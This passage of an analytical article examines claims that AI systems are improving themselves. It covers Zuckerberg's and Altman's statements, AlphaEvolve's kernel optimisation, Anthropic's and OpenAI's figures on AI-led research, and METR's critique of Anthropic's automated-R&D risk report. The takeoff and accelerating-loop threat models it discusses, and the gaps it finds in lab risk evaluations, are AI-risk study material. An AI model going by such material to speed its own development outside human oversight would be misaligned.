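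Zuckerberg seems to have used the words in this broad sense throughout. When another analyst asked how to tell whether Meta was on track for superintelligence, the signs he named included how much Meta's leading models helped to improve its other AI systems. He described self-improving models differently, as a very important area of research, and said that to build superintelligence "you're going to need to develop a way" for models to improve themselves.

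The agent's changes may well have been good, and Meta was well placed to prove it. Zuckerberg told investors that the company had well-developed systems for testing changes to its products, and he credited better recommendations with a 5 percent rise in the time people spent on Facebook that quarter. If the agent had produced a fiftieth of that rise, it would have added 0.1 percent to the time spent, a valuable gain for a company whose apps 3.4 billion people use every day. He gave no figure for the agent's contribution, so outsiders can't judge whether the improvement was undeniable.

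Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, gave a similar example on the call but didn't present it as self-improvement. She said Llama was helping staff deal with bug reports, and that reports about Facebook's feed and notifications in the United States and Canada had fallen by roughly 30 percent in ten months. In both examples a language model helped Meta improve a product, but Zuckerberg's sounds more dramatic because the product itself ran on AI.

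### How the press strengthened the claim

Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reported that Meta researchers claimed to have observed the company's AI systems improving themselves "without human input". Zuckerberg's letter doesn't contain that phrase or mention any researchers. He later said that people on the Facebook team built the agent that made the changes.

Live Science also described an experiment that fits "improving themselves" better than Meta's example does. In October 2024, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested a "Gödel Agent" that could rewrite its own code, including the code it used to find improvements. It did better than human-designed agents on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

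Even this is weaker than it sounds, because an agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools. If the agent rewrites only the program, it can get better at a task while the model stays the same. For example, Voyager, a 2023 bot that plays the video game Minecraft, kept writing new code for itself with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4, but GPT-4 did not improve. An agent like this can make the improvements its current model is able to find, and may then need a better model to go further.

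The reference to Voyager comes from Al-Sibai's article *Zuckerberg Says Meta Is Now Seeing Signs of Advanced AI Improving Itself*. She noticed that Zuckerberg had given no details and asked Meta for some, which most reporters apparently didn't do. But she took self-improvement to mean improvement without human intervention, so she doubted a stronger claim than the one he later explained. She also wrote that he hadn't mentioned the "glimpses" on that day's investor call, but the transcript shows that he had, and it contains the example she was looking for.

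Goldman (2025) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'* that Zuckerberg had "acknowledged" glimpses of AI improving itself. "Acknowledged" implies that the claim was already known to be true, but at that point there was only Zuckerberg's word for it.

### Four meanings of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four different things, which need different evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are:

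| Meaning | What the AI does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Writes some of the code that a laboratory uses to build its next model | AI's share of that code, and the time it saves |
| Improving a part | Finds a better version of one component of its own training or hardware | Measurements of the component and of the whole training process, before and after |
| Directed research | Carries out research projects on questions that people have chosen | Finished projects, with a record of when people had to step in |
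| Accelerating loop | Helps build a successor that is better at building the one after it, so that progress keeps speeding up | Gains over several generations of models, after allowing for extra chips and staff |

Most of the confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Engineers at an AI laboratory can use AI to write most of their code without any of that code affecting how the next model learns. AI can also improve part of its own training once and never find another improvement.

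Zuckerberg's example doesn't fit any of the four, because Facebook's algorithm isn't part of how Meta makes Llama. If the agent had cut the cost of training the next Llama, it would have improved part of that process.

### Altman's "larval version"

Sam Altman's June 2025 claim is mostly about AI helping human researchers with coding and similar tasks. He wrote that the tools OpenAI had already built would help its people find further scientific insights and create better AI systems. He said this wasn't the same as an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code", but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

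IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* quoted Altman in its headline as saying that AI was already rewriting its own code. That is close to the opposite of his caveat, which the article quoted in full. But Altman was partly responsible for the stronger reading, because he began his post by announcing that "the takeoff has started". People who study AI generally use "takeoff" for a period in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, often because AI is helping to improve itself.

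As evidence, he said scientists were telling OpenAI they were "two or three times more productive than they were before AI". He didn't say who the scientists were, whether they worked on AI or how they knew. Such self-reports are unreliable. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI made them faster, but it slowed them down.

Even if the scientists were right, doubling a researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the pace of research, because the chips would still take just as long to run her experiments. If she spends half of a project waiting for experiments to finish, doing the rest of her work twice as fast makes the project only 1.33 times as fast.

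Altman also wrote about loops in which AI does no research. AI products make money, the money pays for more data centers, and the data centers run better AI. Robots might one day build more robots. These loops could speed up AI progress a great deal, but they would happen with any profitable technology that needs large factories, and they make it harder to tell how much AI itself contributes.

### How AlphaEvolve works

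The best-documented case of AI improving a part of its own training is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Google's Gemini language models write its code, and Google used some of that code to train Gemini. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain the method:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that gives any version of the program a score.
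2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other versions that did well and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change, usually as a passage to find and the text that should replace it.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. Weak versions fail quick tests first, which saves the expensive tests for promising ones.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the cycle starts again.

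Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, to produce many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, a stronger model, to produce fewer but better ones. The programs "evolve" in the sense that the evaluator throws out bad versions and AlphaEvolve builds on the good ones, so the method can work even when the models are wrong most of the time.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, and the model stays the same throughout the search. The search improves Gemini only if people then use the new program to train a later version.

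The method depends on the evaluator, which is also its main limitation. A computer has to be able to score each attempt, so Novikov's team ruled out tasks that require experiments by hand. They considered about 100 hours of computing per attempt feasible. Training a whole Gemini model takes far more, so AlphaEvolve can't test an idea by training a new Gemini with it. It can work only on pieces whose quality can be measured in a short test.

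Someone also has to decide what to optimize and write an evaluator that rewards the right thing. Novikov and colleagues say that people define the "what" and AlphaEvolve figures out the "how". Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), said the team could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system for mathematics, found that they put in significant effort over many months, discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true, since an experiment set up in hours may need many revisions before it produces anything useful.

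### What AlphaEvolve improved

The most important result here concerns a kernel, a small, heavily optimized program that runs on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and this multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training. The matrices are too big to process at once, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one by timing each candidate on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

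Novikov's team collected table shapes from real use, had AlphaEvolve develop a rule using half of them, and tested the final rule on the other half, so a rule that fit only the first half would have failed. The rule affects only how the kernel divides up the work, so it couldn't make the answers wrong.

The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind gave the same two figures in its announcement. Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve cut the engineering time from several months to days of automated experiments, but Google DeepMind wrote that it cut the time from "weeks" to days.

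A kernel that runs 23 percent faster can shorten training by only 1 percent, just as a large AI share of code can produce a much smaller gain in speed. The faster kernel takes about 19 percent less time. If that saves 1 percent of the total, the kernel originally took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even cutting its time to zero would have saved no more than that.

AlphaEvolve worked on three other parts of Google's computing:

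| What it changed | Result in 2025 | Connection to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers | Recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity | Indirect, since the capacity serves all of Google |
| A circuit in a future TPU | Removed unnecessary bits | Would affect later models |
| A widely used kernel called FlashAttention | 32 percent faster in one configuration | For running a finished model, not for training one |

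The circuit is the weakest evidence of these, because other design tools independently found the same unnecessary bits at a later stage. Novikov and colleagues disclosed this, which makes their other figures more believable. Still, the 1 percent is Google's measurement of its own private system, and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

Google was already using AI this way well before Zuckerberg and Altman made their claims. According to the announcement, the data center rule had been running for over a year by May 2025.

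### How much a 1 percent saving is worth

A 1 percent saving is small next to the ordinary pace of AI research. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose that these better algorithms make training 3 to 6 times as efficient each year. At a factor of 3, efficiency grows by about 0.3 percent a day, and at a factor of 6 by about 0.5 percent. The number of days of ordinary progress that a 1 percent saving is worth is:

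days = 365 × ln(1 ÷ 0.99) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

This gives 3.3 days at a factor of 3 and 2.0 days at a factor of 6. To match the ordinary pace alone, AlphaEvolve would have to find another saving of this size every two or three days, or about 110 to 180 a year.

The saving still has value. If a training run uses $100 million worth of computing, a 1 percent saving is worth $1 million, and Google saves again on every later run that uses the kernel. Ordinary progress also consists partly of many small gains like this one, so a tool that finds them with little effort could matter a lot if it works in many places. The engineering time saved may be worth more than the computing saved. If development of the next Gemini had been held up until this kernel was ready, a few months' less work could have brought the model forward by far more than three days, but nobody has said that it was held up.

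A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. The agent had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what data to keep in a computer's fast memory. Google's chief scientist for AI, Jeff Dean, said one of the agent's circuit designs was so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google had put it into the next generation of TPUs. He didn't identify the circuit, so it could be the one from 2025 or a new one. The post has no new figure for Gemini's training time.

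AlphaEvolve's largest gains in training speed were on customers' models. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger got roughly a fourfold speedup on models that simulate molecules. These gains are much larger than the 1 percent for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already spent years removing waste from Gemini. But AlphaEvolve doesn't run on Klarna's or Schrödinger's models, so speeding them up doesn't improve AlphaEvolve.

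### When a gain feeds the next one

AlphaEvolve can indirectly help improve itself. It makes Gemini cheaper to train, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model. For progress to speed up, though, each gain has to lead to another at least as large.

Suppose a 1 percent saving lets Google train a slightly better Gemini, and AlphaEvolve uses that model to find a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25, and so on. The total savings level off at about 2 percent. The feedback is real and doubles the original gain, but it doesn't produce a takeoff. If each saving instead led to one 1.2 times as large, the tenth would be about 5 percent, and the savings would keep growing until something else limited them.

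AlphaEvolve is probably much closer to the first case. Google could use the 1 percent saving to train Gemini for 1 percent longer, but that would improve the model very little, and a slightly better model won't find many savings that its predecessor missed. Gemini has improved a lot since 2025, but mainly for other reasons. So AlphaEvolve is good evidence that AI can improve a part of its own training, but almost no evidence of an accelerating loop.

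### Research led by AI in 2026

By 2026, laboratories were making claims about whole research projects. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. It adds that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way, which is a further inference. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents edit entire files. Even so, the company treated AI that can build itself as hypothetical, writing that it "would be" a major development.

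In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the index measures human-directed research. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to want a sample that people have checked.

Like AI's share of code, the 26 percent doesn't measure a gain in speed. If the work that Claude now leads used to take up 26 percent of researchers' time and now takes none of it, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure would be lower if people spend time supervising Claude, and higher if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. To double the pace just by taking over people's work, Claude would have to free up half of their time.

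OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities, so this is also directed research. According to Help Net Security, a trade publication, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be very useful, but people have to supervise it.

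Measuring whether an AI can replace a researcher is difficult even for the company that built it. In a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. The model was already getting near-perfect results on most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this ability. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

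METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. It objected to the survey's small size, Anthropic's framing of it and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The size alone is a serious problem. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that Claude couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could still disagree, by the usual 95 percent standard. A larger survey would help only if employees were good judges of the question.

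Anthropic's conclusion may have been right anyway. The company later estimated that Claude led under 1 percent of research that February, which is consistent with that conclusion, although this figure also comes from Anthropic.

METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do the whole job, a point that applies well beyond this report. For example, people in a laboratory might still choose every project and interpret every result, while agents run the experiments in a third of the time. No AI there could replace a researcher, but the laboratory might build new models much sooner. A company therefore can't rule out an accelerating loop just by showing that its AI still needs people.

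### Whether the pace has changed

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains the most direct statement about pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, which it described as early signs of acceleration, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Yet in that same month, Claude wrote most of Anthropic's merged code and led a quarter of its research.

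Anthropic has commercial reasons to want a high number and, in a report about risk, some reason to want a low one. An estimate below 2 also depends on imagining how fast Anthropic would be without AI, which nobody there has experienced for some time. But it is what one would expect if AI speeds up some of the work and people still do the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. A model that writes code even faster won't ease that bottleneck much unless Anthropic also trusts it to review the code.

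In July 2026, a year after describing Meta's AI as improving itself slowly "for now", Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected.

An accelerating loop could still produce a speedup below 2, because it would start small. How the speedup changes from one model to the next matters more than its size at one moment. METR's pilot study of November 2026 made this kind of comparison on a small scale and found that people with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast at one research task as people with the older Opus 4.6.

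If every new model brought a gain like this for all research, progress would speed up quickly, unless each model also took more research to build than the last. If the next model needs 1.8 times as much research as Fable 5 did, the extra work cancels out the faster pace, and the model takes just as long to build. Nobody knows how fast the amount of research needed is growing, and METR's result is weak evidence about research as a whole because it comes from a single task that a computer can score as easily as AlphaEvolve's kernel.

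A laboratory could learn more by repeating METR's comparison with each new model, on a range of tasks that includes choosing experiments and interpreting unclear results. It would have to give both groups the same number of chips. Companies are buying chips so fast that it would otherwise be easy to mistake the effect of more chips for self-improvement. On the day of Zuckerberg's letter, Meta expected to invest $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than in 2024, and planned a similar increase for 2026. If Meta's models had then started to improve twice as fast, the added chips alone might have explained it.
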